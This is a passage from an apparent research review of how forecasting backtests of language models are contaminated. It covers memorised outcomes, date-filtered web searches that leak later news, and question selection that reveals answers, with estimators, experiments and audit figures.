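Suppose the honest forecast that the harbour will reopen is 0.30. It reopens, so the honest Brier score is 0.49. With w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 0.65 and the score falls to 0.1225, a drop of 0.3675, or 75% of the improvement that full recall would bring. Even w = 0.1 brings 19%. Nobody would suspect from a forecast of 0.65 that the model had read the answer. Partial recall helps this much because the Brier score squares the error. On a test that only counts right answers, a model that recalls half of the answers it would otherwise miss gets half of the possible gain.

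The improvement also depends on b₀. If the forecast without leakage had been 0.90, full recall could have improved the score by only 0.01. According to the formula, leakage helps most on questions the model would otherwise have got badly wrong, provided its training text covered the outcome.

The formula assumes that recall never misleads, but it sometimes does. When Fezzi asked models what they remembered about cancer trials, 30% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 53% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the trials they remembered as stopped had run to completion. On questions where recall is wrong, w would be negative and memory would make the score worse. The next two estimators do not need this assumption, because they measure the net effect of everything the model remembers.

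### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Estimating B requires information from outside the backtest, such as a known training cutoff. The effect of recency fades gradually as questions move away from the cutoff, but any boost from memorised outcomes should stop at the cutoff. The tester can take questions that resolved within, say, 90 days of the cutoff and compare the average scores before and after it. A more careful version, which economists call regression discontinuity, fits a line to the scores on each side and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

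This method assumes that the score without memorised outcomes would have changed smoothly across the cutoff. If so, any sudden worsening at the cutoff equals L just before it. The assumption fails if the questions also change at that point, for instance because a platform starts asking harder ones. The method also needs the right cutoff date, and the dates developers state are often imprecise.

Other problems make the jump too small. Articles about an event keep appearing for months, so a model may have read little about outcomes from the last weeks before its cutoff. Some outcomes from just after the cutoff are nearly certain beforehand, such as an election with a decisive lead in the polls, and a model can predict those correctly without having memorised them. So even when the jump is small, there may be much more leakage for earlier outcomes.

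To correct a whole backtest, the tester would have to extend the honest curve backwards from the clean questions, and the result depends heavily on the curve's shape. Zhang and Stadie tried this for GPT-4o on a set of dated programming problems. The implied correction to its pass rate ranged from −0.105 to 0.172, depending on the curve and how much of the later data they used.

### Comparing with a clean model

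Another way to estimate B, called difference-in-differences, uses a second model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Both models answer the same questions, weighted so that the periods before and after the target's cutoff have the same mix. The tester records how much each model's Brier score changes from the first period to the second. Recency and any remaining shift in the questions should affect both models, so subtracting the second model's change from the target's leaves B.

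Suppose the target's score goes from 0.16 before the cutoff to 0.22 after it, while the clean model's goes from 0.20 to 0.22. B is then 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. The target's leakage-adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, the same as the clean model's. If higher scores are better, the tester subtracts B instead.

The clean model can be weaker than the target, because a constant difference cancels out, but its score must change by the same amount as the target's would have without leakage. Few models meet this condition. A model that is clean because it is old gets little benefit from recency, so the estimate counts the target's legitimate benefit as leakage. Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this by deliberately replacing GPT-5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the clean model. Their estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055, although neither figure differs significantly from zero.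 A mismatch in the other direction would hide real leakage.

*MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), a study of stock forecasts, compares models with different cutoffs. An earlier version called this comparison a quasi-experiment. The current version drops that description because models with different cutoffs also have different release dates, and hence different architectures and training text. Any of these differences could also affect how well the models forecast.

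Even a control model that cannot memorise anything may mislead. Fezzi trained a simple statistical model on cancer trials that had started by 2015 and tested it on later ones. Its AUC fell from 0.789 on the trials with the oldest posted results to 0.550 on those with the newest. The model relied on the number of patients enrolled, which the registry replaces with the actual count once a trial ends. This count revealed the outcome in the older group, because stopped trials had enrolled far fewer patients, but not in the newer group. The language models' scores fell less steeply than the statistical model's, so this comparison would have indicated no memorisation even though the language models could name most of the trials.

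### Why rewording a question can only detect leakage

A third method needs neither a cutoff date nor a second model. The tester asks each question in several wordings, averages the forecasts to remove the noise that wording adds, and looks for a pattern in the errors. Imagine a set of questions on which the honest forecast is always 50% and half the events happen. With w = 0.5, the model gives 75% to the events that happened and 25% to the others. An honest 75% forecast should come true three times in four, but these come true every time. The forecasts are too timid in exactly the direction of the truth, and this produces a positive covariance between the forecast and the remaining error. If the honest forecast equals a well-calibrated crowd price c, then

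Cov(P, Y − P) = w(1 − w) × the average of c(1 − c).

B cannot be estimated from this covariance, because different amounts of recall can produce the same value. The covariance is the same at w = 0.2, where recall lowers the honest Brier score by 36%, as at w = 0.8, where recall lowers it by 96%. It is zero at w = 1, so it cannot distinguish a model that recalls every answer perfectly from one that recalls nothing.

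The probe is also fragile. Models tend to be overconfident, which pushes the covariance below zero, so the tester must first recalibrate the forecasts on clean questions. Zhang and Stadie tried this on Qwen3.5 with eight wordings per question. They found a significant signal with one standard calibration method but not with another, so the probe failed a stability test they had set in advance. The probe also assumes that the model recalls the outcome equally well however the question is phrased, which is doubtful given Zhang, Dev and colleagues' findings on rewritten questions.

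*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) estimates how likely a model is to recall each outcome and tests whether its forecasts are more accurate where that likelihood is higher. For companies' capital spending, a one-standard-deviation increase in the likelihood strengthened the link between forecast and outcome by about 12%. The effect was no longer significant after the training cutoff, where it should have persisted if well-documented companies were simply easier to forecast.

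### Planting the answers

To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie needed a model with known leakage. They took two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open model not yet turned into an assistant, and trained both further on about 95 million tokens of text. They mixed in news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026, the pretend cutoff. One copy was trained on documents that stated the outcomes, and the other on the same documents with the outcomes removed, so that it gained the same recent background without the answers. They used a separate model to check that it could answer each question from the full document but not from the edited one.

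The experiment used 988 questions, leaving out those the original model already answered correctly with confidence. Zhang and Stadie randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its documents. They then measured how much lower the leaky model's Brier score was than the clean model's.

With no documents, the difference was −0.003, indistinguishable from zero. It rose at every step, to about 0.01 with one document, 0.04 with sixteen and 0.063 with 64. A single article can therefore have an effect, at least when a model reads it in a fairly small body of text. Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed Hubble, a set of models that other researchers had trained from scratch with test questions planted in the training text. In an 8-billion-parameter model, one copy of a question raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and sixteen copies raised it by 21 points.

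The partial-recall formula predicted the saving reasonably well. Zhang and Stadie estimated w from how far the leaky copy's probabilities had moved, then used the formula to predict the saving for questions grouped by the clean copy's error. At 64 documents, the saving rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest. The prediction fell within the 95% interval for four of the five groups at 16 documents and three of the five at 64. The largest miss was in the hardest fifth, where the formula overestimated the leakage. The pull there was only about 0.16, compared with roughly 0.5 in the three easiest groups. The model seems to have been less able to use outcomes that contradicted what it would otherwise have predicted.

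Sorting questions by the clean copy's error may also exaggerate the pattern, because the saving is that same error minus the leaky copy's. As a check, Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand. At 64 documents, the saving was 0.068 in each of the two more predictable thirds and 0.053 in the least predictable third, where the formula gave 0.127. The experiment therefore supports the idea that leakage reduces error most where the clean copy's forecast turned out badly wrong, but gives no sign that it helps more on questions the crowd found uncertain.

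The planted leak also tested the jump method. Within 90 days of the pretend cutoff, the leaky copy's scores showed a jump of 0.052 and the clean copy's showed a jump of 0.012. At a date 120 days earlier, where there was no jump to find, the leaky copy's jump was −0.014. The method found the leak in the right place but overestimated its size, since the true average improvement across the 988 questions was 0.024.

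Part of the excess came from a side effect. 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", and the leaky copy's forecasts shifted towards "no" in general, by nine or ten percentage points. This did little harm to its Brier score before the pretend cutoff, where few events had happened, but raised the score by 0.028 after the cutoff, where 35.5% of events had happened. The jump method cannot separate an improvement from leakage before the cutoff from a worsening due to the side effect after it. A jump therefore measures the total effect of contamination around the cutoff, and adding it to a backtest score as a correction could overstate the leak.

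### Results for frontier models

In tests on real models, Zhang and Stadie mostly found no clear jump at the documented cutoff. They used MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 to allow for changes in the questions. The estimated jumps were −0.009 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.022 for Kimi K2.6, −0.051 for GPT-5.4 and 0.034 for GPT-5.5, and none was significant.

They also compared five models, before and after July 2025, with GPT-5, which was clean on all the questions. The last column of the table gives the smallest effect that the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting.

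| Model | Gap before adjustment | Gap after subtracting GPT-5's | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

Every gap before adjustment is positive and could be mistaken for leakage, but no adjusted gap is significantly above zero. This is only weak evidence against leakage, because the comparison would probably have missed an effect the size of the average saving in the planted experiment, 0.024, which is about half the lowest detection limit in the table. The adjusted gaps for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly negative, probably because GPT-5 was an imperfect match and the adjustment overcorrected. The same error could hide a modest leak. Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as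 2026, so July 2025 may fall well inside the training period, and leakage spread evenly over that period would cancel out in the comparison.

The jump method detects contamination where it is already well documented. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, GPT-4o's pass rate fell 9 percentage points more than the clean models' did at GPT-4o's own cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell 9.5 points more than theirs at its own cutoff. Neither model showed a significant fall at the other models' cutoffs. The Claude result became marginal once Zhang and Stadie allowed for the problems' difficulty.

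Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of memorised outcomes in the forecasting results. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models submitted while questions were still open, so these cannot contain leaked outcomes. Zhang and Stadie put the same questions to GPT-5.5 afterwards and compared its scores with the archived scores of its relatives GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage over them dropped by 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its cutoff of 1 December 2025.

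The estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. When Zhang and Stadie moved the assumed cutoff 30 or 60 days later, the jump shrank by about as much as expected if there were a single break on 1 December. Moving it 60 days earlier gave a result that did not fit this pattern, but left only 18 questions before the assumed cutoff. The method also found jumps of up to 0.048 in size at dates where no cutoff fell, some of them statistically significant, so it is noisier than its intervals suggest. The jump at GPT-5.5's cutoff is still larger than any of these.

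It is also more than twice the 0.034 from the comparison with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. Zhang and Stadie note that those two models have cutoffs in January 2026 and may have memorised many of the same outcomes, in which case subtracting their scores removes part of the leak. This explanation is plausible. Fezzi offers separate evidence that GPT-5.5 has memorised outcomes. When it gave a definite answer about how cancer trials had ended, it was right 79% of the time.

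Zhang and Stadie describe their finding as a contamination footprint at the cutoff, not an accusation against OpenAI. They do not use it to calculate a leakage-adjusted score because it covers only questions near the cutoff and may include side effects like those in the planted experiment. Repeating the test on another model would require live forecasts from a closely related model on both sides of the tested model's cutoff, and few benchmarks have collected these.

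## Later news that reaches the model through search

Even a model whose training ended long before the as-of date can find the outcome by searching the web. Most forecasting systems search because a model's training text is months old by the time it makes a forecast. In a backtest, testers often rely on the search engine's date filter, such as Google's "before:" operator, to exclude pages that report the result.

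### What a date filter lets through

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested search engines' date filters on Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. One question, which opened on 11 November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The researchers limited the search to pages from before the opening date. One result was a database of North Korean missile tests that an American think tank had first published in 2017 but had kept updating with launches through 2023, so it contained the answer.

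A date filter can't prevent this, because it checks the date that the search engine has on record, while the testing program downloads the page in its current form. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, express the problem in symbols. With t again as the as-of date, let T be the later date of the backtest, W_T the web as it stands at T, and S(Q, W_T) the results of searching it with the queries Q. A date-filtered search keeps

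{d ∈ S(Q, W_T) : date(d) ≤ t},

whereas a search on the as-of date would have returned S(Q, W_t). The filtered set contains today's versions of the pages and depends on dates that may be wrong or missing.

A strict date filter can also remove legitimate evidence, since it drops undated pages even if they were public at t. Only 36.8% of the documents that Tao and colleagues collected from four search services had a publication date. Of the dated documents, 6.7% were dated after the day of collection. These were typically pages about sports matches that carried the date of the match, where the publisher first posts a preview and later replaces it with the result.

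Wikipedia pages also leak later news. The developers of the AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, asked a search service whether the chess player Arjun Erigaisi would keep his rating, with a date limit of 21 July 2024. The reply included his passing 2800 points in December 2024 and his result in a 2025 tournament.

Later news can also appear beside an article that nobody has changed. The missile search returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing from after the limit, but the website had added a box of related articles, and one snippet in it described a launch in December 2023. Live price displays have the same effect. When the AIA Forecaster's developers asked about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, again with a limit of 21 July 2024, the reply contained the price on 23 July 2025 and an inference that the price a year earlier had probably been lower.

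Some testers also check the date a page gives for its own last update, as the bot FiveThirtyNine did. This check would have missed a leak on the question "Will an additional state join NATO before 2024?", which opened on 18 November 2021. The filtered search returned a guide to the candidates in the 2020 US presidential election, where few people would think to look for news about Finland. The page gave 2020 as its last update, but its text said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023 and included other facts from 2024.

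A page can reveal an outcome by what it omits. For a question from October 2021 on whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war before 2024, so a reader could infer that none had occurred. A program that looks for statements of the outcome would find nothing to remove. The filter also missed a simpler clue, the date June 2025 in the page's web address.

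### How often date filters fail

El Lahib and colleagues tested Google searches on 393 resolved Metaculus questions and DuckDuckGo searches on 389 of them. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers collected roughly 100 pages, using the question's opening date as the limit. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then read each page, along with the question and its correct answer, and scored any later information from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the page contains no later information, or only irrelevant later information such as a 2024 copyright notice. For each score from 1 to 4, the table shows how many questions had at least one page with that score or higher.

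| Score | What the later information gives away | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | On the topic, but no help with the answer | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or more | A weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more | A strong hint, or the answer to part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

For example, if a question asked whether two countries would ratify a treaty, news that one of their parliaments had introduced a ratification bill would score 3. An omission that hints at the answer, as in the Iran timeline, scores 3 at most.

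Two people scored 134 of the pages by hand to check the model's judgement. They agreed with it exactly on 76.1% of pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same score. Most disagreements were small. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. For identifying pages that give the answer, the model's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.82 out of 1.

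This is good agreement for individual pages, but the percentages for questions are less certain. A question counts as leaking if the judge flags any one of about 100 pages, so wrongly flagging one page in 500 would wrongly mark about 18% of questions. A sample of 134 pages is too small to rule out an error rate that low. The researchers also used these pages to check the judge's instructions while refining them, so agreement may be slightly lower on new pages. On the other hand, the judge received only extracts from long pages, so it may have missed some leaks.

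Older questions leaked more. For questions that opened in 2021 or 2022, 46% to 48% of pages on both search engines contained some later information, relevant or not. The share was 34.5% on Google and 31.4% on DuckDuckGo for 2023, and 26.6% and 27.7% for 2025. The set has no questions from 2024. El Lahib and colleagues attribute the pattern to publishers having had more time to update pages that predate the older questions. More than half of the pages belong to 2025 questions, so a backtest that relied mainly on older questions would probably have leaked more than the averages suggest.

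### What the leaks do to a score

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. They had gpt-oss-120b forecast each question several times with different sets of pages. The questions opened after the model's training cutoff, so memory should not have helped it much.

With no pages, the model had a Brier score of 0.244, barely better than always answering 50%. With an average of 73.5 clean pages per question, it scored 0.242. With only the leaking pages, those rated 3 or 4, it scored 0.108, from an average of 4.8 pages per question. The median squared error was 0.102 with clean pages and 0.014 with leaking ones, so the typical forecast went from about 32 percentage points off to about 12.

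The score might have fallen further with different instructions. The prompt told the model that the conditions for resolving the question had not yet been met, and advised it to give extra weight to the status quo. A model that followed this advice would have had some reason to distrust a page reporting the event. With only the pages that gave the answer, an average of 2.6 per question, the model scored 0.129, which was 0.021 worse than with the strong hints included. El Lahib and colleagues think the extra pages helped to confirm the answer, but with only 93 questions the difference may be chance.

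A typical backtest would gain less than 0.134, because the researchers chose these questions for having a leak. If the same improvement applied to 41% of questions and the rest gained nothing, the average would be about 0.055. Strong hints on other questions would raise this figure. Mixing the leaking pages with clean ones, as a real search does, would probably lower it, but the experiment did not test this. Even half of 0.055 would exceed the 0.02 difference that has separated systems in published comparisons.

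The same model, gpt-oss-120b, served as both judge and forecaster. If it misreads a page as confirming the outcome, it may both label the page a leak and forecast accurately from it. The judge also knew the correct answer, so it may have been more likely to see a leak in a page that happened to point to that answer. El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge the risk of shared misreadings and recommend using different models for the two roles.

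Tao and colleagues' experiment avoids the problem of choosing questions because they leak. In September 2026, they saved search results for prediction-market questions that were still open. After 60 of the questions had resolved, they reran the same queries with each search service's date filter and had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from the results. Google had released the model before the questions opened, so any leaked outcome had to come from the search.

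| Source of the results | Results with later information, without and with filter | Questions with the outcome all but stated, without and with filter | Brier score with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved before resolution | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, searched afterwards | 42%, 18% | 87%, 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched afterwards | 31%, 27% | 90%, 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, searched afterwards | 32%, 17% | 73%, 43% | 0.194 |

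The saved results cannot contain later news, so the 10% in the first row is how often the judge flagged something innocent, such as a film's review score that was already above the threshold in the question. The rates for the later searches are far higher. With Exa's filtered results, the model scored much better than the market prices, which had a Brier score of 0.176 across the whole batch. The filter removed every result that Exa had dated after the limit but let undated ones through, which made up 61% of its results. The improvement with Serper, which returns Google's results, was not statistically significant.

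These leaks appeared within weeks of the as-of date, so using recent questions does not solve the problem. The subject matter probably made the leakage worse. Of the 60 questions, 44 were about sports and culture, and the leaking pages were mostly final scores, company earnings and lists of product updates, which appear on many web pages as soon as they are known.

### Old pages that later events made prominent

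A search can favour the right answer even if every page it returns was public on the as-of date and has not changed since, because later events can affect how the pages are ranked. Suppose that in April a local newspaper reported that a small firm had won the contract to repair the harbour, and hardly anyone read the article. In June the firm finished early, and national newspapers linked to the April report. A search engine that takes links into account may now rank that report first, whereas a forecaster searching on the as-of date of 1 May would have found it far down the list, below more pessimistic articles.

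Paleka and colleagues found several searches that seem to show this effect. They searched Google for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, over a year before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The first result was a misdated page containing later information. The second explained how the Electoral College works, which is an odd result for "jan 6" unless the engine associated the date with the events of 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

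Neither search proves that later events changed the ranking. That would require a record of what Google returned for these terms at the time, and a large virology institute could have ranked highly in a search for its city anyway. Paleka and colleagues present this effect as a strong hypothesis, and their other examples make it more convincing. A search for "October 7", limited to results from before 2022, returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although Hamas attacked Israel on that date in 2023. With the same limit, "June 18" returned ordinary results about the date and nothing about the Battle of Waterloo, which took place on 18 June 1815. A search for "Yamal" limited to the first half of 2022 had among its top five results a discussion of the footballer Lamine Yamal, who was then 14 and known only to readers of a forum for Barcelona fans.

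These examples do not show how much the ranking improves a forecast. Tao and colleagues compared saved and repeated searches. Their results include any such improvement, but cannot separate it from the effect of the much more obvious leaks in the pages themselves. Removing pages does not help, because the bias comes from the ranking, not from any single page. A search that only matches words would avoid the bias, though Paleka and colleagues expect it to find worse evidence. An archive of old pages would still have the bias if a current search engine ranked them.

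### How removing leaking pages can bias a test

Paleka and colleagues point out that removing a page because it contains later news can also make a forecaster look better than it is. An earlier version of the page existed on the as-of date and may have pointed towards the wrong answer, and removing the page keeps the forecaster from seeing that version too.

Suppose the port operator's website said on 1 May that repairs would last until August, and the operator rewrote the page in June to announce the reopening. The tester's program detects the announcement and removes the page. The model then forecasts 0.60 from the remaining news and gets a Brier score of 0.16. With the page as it stood on 1 May, the model might have forecast 0.40 and scored 0.36. Removing the page hides the outcome from the model, but it also removes the August estimate that would have misled it.

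Removing a page can also make a forecaster look worse, if the earlier version supported the correct forecast. The two effects may not cancel out, because publishers have more reason to rewrite a page when events have proved it wrong, so misleading pages may be more likely to disappear. The only way to restore what the model should have seen is to find the old version of the page.

### Why some audits find so little leakage

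The AIA Forecaster's developers checked their own backtest on 2024 ForecastBench questions for leaks and reported them in about 1.65% of search results. They used a language model to check 4,411 search responses for signs of later knowledge, and it flagged 236, or 5.35%.

The developers checked 502 search records by hand to see how reliable the flags were. The judge had correctly flagged 16 leaks and missed nine. It had correctly passed 412 clean records and wrongly flagged 65. The developers concluded that about 47 of the 236 flags were real and that the judge had missed another 26 leaks, for a total of about 73 leaks in 4,411 responses.

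The estimate of 26 missed leaks is probably too low. Flagged records made up 16% of the hand-checked sample, three times their share of the full set, so the sample overrepresented the leaks that the judge catches. Nine of the 421 unflagged records in the sample were leaks. At that rate, the 4,175 unflagged records in the full set would contain about 89 leaks, and the overall leak rate would be about 3%. These estimates are rough because they depend on only nine cases and assume that the sample was otherwise representative.

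The developers also checked in two ways how much the leaks affected the score. When they removed everything the judge flagged, the Brier score went from 0.1159 to 0.1161. When they instead replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags, it rose to 0.1166. The first change is tiny even though about four in five flags were false alarms. The second check, which the developers call "worst-case", is less severe than that name suggests, because a single leak can reveal an answer and questions with up to four flags kept their original forecasts. Neither check covers the leaks that the judge missed, which may outnumber those it caught. Both are still good evidence that the flagged leaks contributed little to this score.

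Much of the difference between 1.65% and El Lahib and colleagues' 71% comes from what each percentage counts. The first is a share of search responses, and the second is a share of questions with at least one strongly leaking page among about 100. If each result leaks with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that a question with n results has at least one leak is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

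If each page independently has a probability r = 0.0165 of leaking the answer, the chance that at least one of n = 99 pages does so is 81%. El Lahib and colleagues' audit covered roughly that many Google pages per question. A low leakage rate per page can therefore affect most of the questions in a test.

In practice, leaks often cluster in the same questions, so they affect fewer questions than the formula predicts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that screens its search results. A second model flagged leaks in 21 of the 1,377 results that passed the screen (1.5%), affecting 14 of the 76 questions that used web search (18.4%). With about 18 results per question, the formula would give 24%. In *OracleProto* (2026), a judge flagged a similar share of screened results, 137 of 10,000 (1.37%). Human reviewers confirmed that all 137 were leaks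 and found none in a sample of 1,000 results that the judge had passed.

The most serious leaks, pages that gave the answer, seem to have been similarly rare in El Lahib and colleagues' study. The 93 questions in their forecasting experiment had an average of 2.6 such pages each. If this is typical of the 41% of questions with at least one such page, about 1% of all the Google pages gave an answer away.

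Different units do not fully explain why the studies' leakage rates differ. Tao and colleagues also counted individual results, and 17% to 27% of theirs contained later information after filtering, probably in part because they used many sports questions. The search services also differed, and the AIA Forecaster's developers had blocked pages that often leaked, including Wikipedia pages on chess players, historical weather reports for French cities and share-price histories. Dates matter too. El Lahib and colleagues included questions from as early as 2021, so the pages about them had years to change.

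The leakage rate also depends on the model doing the searching. The AIA Forecaster's developers tested gpt-oss-120b in their system on a separate set of prediction-market questions from 2025. Its Brier score of 0.1076 was better than the market's 0.1106 and the next-best model's 0.1195. The developers then found that 17.09% of its search queries had returned later information, affecting 57% of the questions. They concluded that the lead was an illusion and that the model's results were almost impossible to evaluate.

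## Questions whose selection reveals the answer

A model with no leaked information in its weights and no search tool can still infer outcomes from the questions a tester chose. Suppose that on 1 July a tester collects old questions about the closed harbour and keeps only those that have already resolved, including one that asks whether the harbour will reopen by 31 December. If the harbour had stayed closed, that question would still be unresolved and the tester would have left it out, so its presence in the test means the answer is yes.

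Bayes' rule shows how strong such a clue is. Let p be the honest probability of yes, a the chance that the question enters the test if the answer is yes, and b the chance that it enters if the answer is no. For a forecaster who knows how the tester chose the questions, the odds of yes are

p/(1 − p) × a/b.

If the choice of question doesn't depend on the outcome, a equals b and the odds stay the same. In the harbour example b is zero, so yes is certain. Weaker selection also changes the odds. If a question writer is 20 times as likely to ask about an event that happened as about one that didn't, a probability of 5% before accounting for selection becomes 51% afterwards.

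A model can exploit this shortcut without reasoning its way to it. Paleka and colleagues point out that trying to score well can unintentionally lead to exploiting such shortcuts. Tuning a system on questions selected in the same way could easily have this effect. The methods for measuring memorised outcomes don't address the problem, since *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* assumes that a fixed model without search gets no help from leakage on questions that resolve after its cutoff.

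### Keeping only resolved questions

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a backtest run in 2025 that includes a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had resolved by 2025, the answer had to be no. Questions about whether something will last until a date can resolve early only as no, while those about whether something will happen by a date can resolve early only as yes.

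*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 914 test questions that had all resolved by January 2024, though some had much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of them, or about 35 questions, had resolved early. They found that at least 10% had done so in the original version of PROPHET, a benchmark whose questions had all resolved by August 2024.

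If a forecaster who didn't know the answers would have given these events a 50% chance, knowing them would improve the average Brier score by about 0.01 on the first set and 0.025 on the second. If the forecaster would have given them 30%, the improvements would be 0.019 and 0.049. Halawi and colleagues' system trailed the crowd by 0.03, so even the smaller share of such events could matter.

The selection also puts the human crowd at a disadvantage. Its members forecast while the questions were open and could not know which ones a researcher would later keep. If they gave 30% to each of 100 events and 30 happened, they were well calibrated. But a test that keeps only the events that happened early gives them a score of 0.49 on those questions. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that these flaws inflated any published result. They also say that such questions may not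 change the ranking of systems if all the systems exploit them equally.

A later version of *PROPHET* (Tao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) replaced the questions with ones from Polymarket that resolved in January 2025. It still selects questions by resolution date, so those with later deadlines can enter if they resolve early. It also adds a filter that uses hindsight. For each news article, a language model estimates how much the reported event raised the probability of the answer that turned out to be correct. A question enters the main set only if the estimated increase for at least one article is more than 0.7. The main set has 612 questions, and the other 43 form a secondary set.

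The filter is meant to remove questions that the available news could not settle. It is especially likely to remove upsets that no article foreshadowed, so a forecaster who trusts the news will look better on the main set than in practice. Tao, Bai and colleagues also found that models forecast much better when given the articles that most supported the correct answer. They took this as a sign that few answers had leaked, but leaked answers would produce the same improvement.

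*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a similar filter in Hindcast, a backtest that keeps only Polymarket questions on which earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that won. The paper's own benchmark, FABench, avoids that filter but still selects on resolution. Its as-of date is 1 July 2026, and every question had resolved by 17 September, even though some deadlines are as late as the end of the year. One example question is whether GPT-6 will be released by 30 September. Market questions had to resolve by 16 September to qualify, so this one could qualify only if GPT-6 had been released by then. The median deadline is about 1 September, so at least half of the questions do not have this problem.

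### Questions written from reports of the event

Benchmark developers can get many more questions by having a language model write them from news articles. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, used this method to build Daily Oracle, which had 31,510 questions from 2020 to 2024 when they analysed it. From each article, a model wrote two true-or-false questions, one answered yes and one answered no, and two multiple-choice questions. The article's publication date served as the resolution date.

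News articles mostly report things that happened, often in detail that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One Daily Oracle question asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. An honest forecaster would give this a probability close to zero and be wrong, since the question exists only because someone found the body. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they call this judgement subjective.

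Adding a matching question whose answer is no balances the numbers of yes and no answers but doesn't remove the clues in the wording. One such question asks whether the prosecution's key witness in the New York hush money trial will be "someone other than Michael Cohen", which suggests that it will be Cohen. A multiple-choice question asks where the second known US case of bird flu in a human will be reported by March 2024, and so reveals that there will be one.

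To measure how much a question's wording reveals about its answer, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to predict answers from the question text alone. They split the questions by date so that the model could not learn from later ones, and balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time.

| Questions | Accuracy from guessing | DeBERTa's accuracy |
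|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, four choices | 25% | up to 80% |
| Four-choice questions from a rebuilt version of its pipeline | 25% | 55% |
| Metaculus | 50% | 55% |
| Manifold | 50% | 59% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text instead reports over 80% on Daily Oracle's binary questions, so it is unclear which format the 80% belongs to, but it is far above chance for either. Some of DeBERTa's success may reflect real knowledge of how often certain kinds of event happen, which could also explain its small advantage on Metaculus and Manifold, but such knowledge is unlikely to account for 80%. Dai and colleagues' best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was far more capable than DeBERTa but got only 62% of the multiple-choice questions from 2024 right without search. Claude had no special training on these questions, so the clues probably matter most for systems that developers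 tune on similar ones.

In the published version of their paper, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that generating questions from news favours events that occurred, and that the wrong options may be less plausible than the right one. They mainly use the dataset to study how accuracy changes over time, and clues that stay equally strong from year to year would affect that study less than a measurement of forecasting skill.

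They also had a language model score each question on seven criteria, including whether it revealed later information and whether anyone could have answered it before publication. When four people applied the criteria to 60 questions, their agreement on whether a question could have been answered before publication was barely better than chance (kappa 0.02). This gives little reason to rely on that check, although kappa can be low simply because nearly every question passes.

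Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues' earlier *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) used a similar news-based question set. Its instructions to the question writer forbid any hint that the question was created after its supposed date. Such instructions can improve the wording, but they can't change which events made the news. The wording also needs checking, since Wang and colleagues report that over 40% of the selected questions in another news-based set, OpenForesight, contained the answer before editing.

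### Companies that disappear from the questions

Writing questions afterwards can also leave out events that a forecaster would have had to consider. Paleka and colleagues describe a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. After the shutdown, journalists write less about the company, so a program that generates questions from the news is unlikely to produce this one. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes the same survivorship bias in financial tests, many of which cover only companies that still exist.

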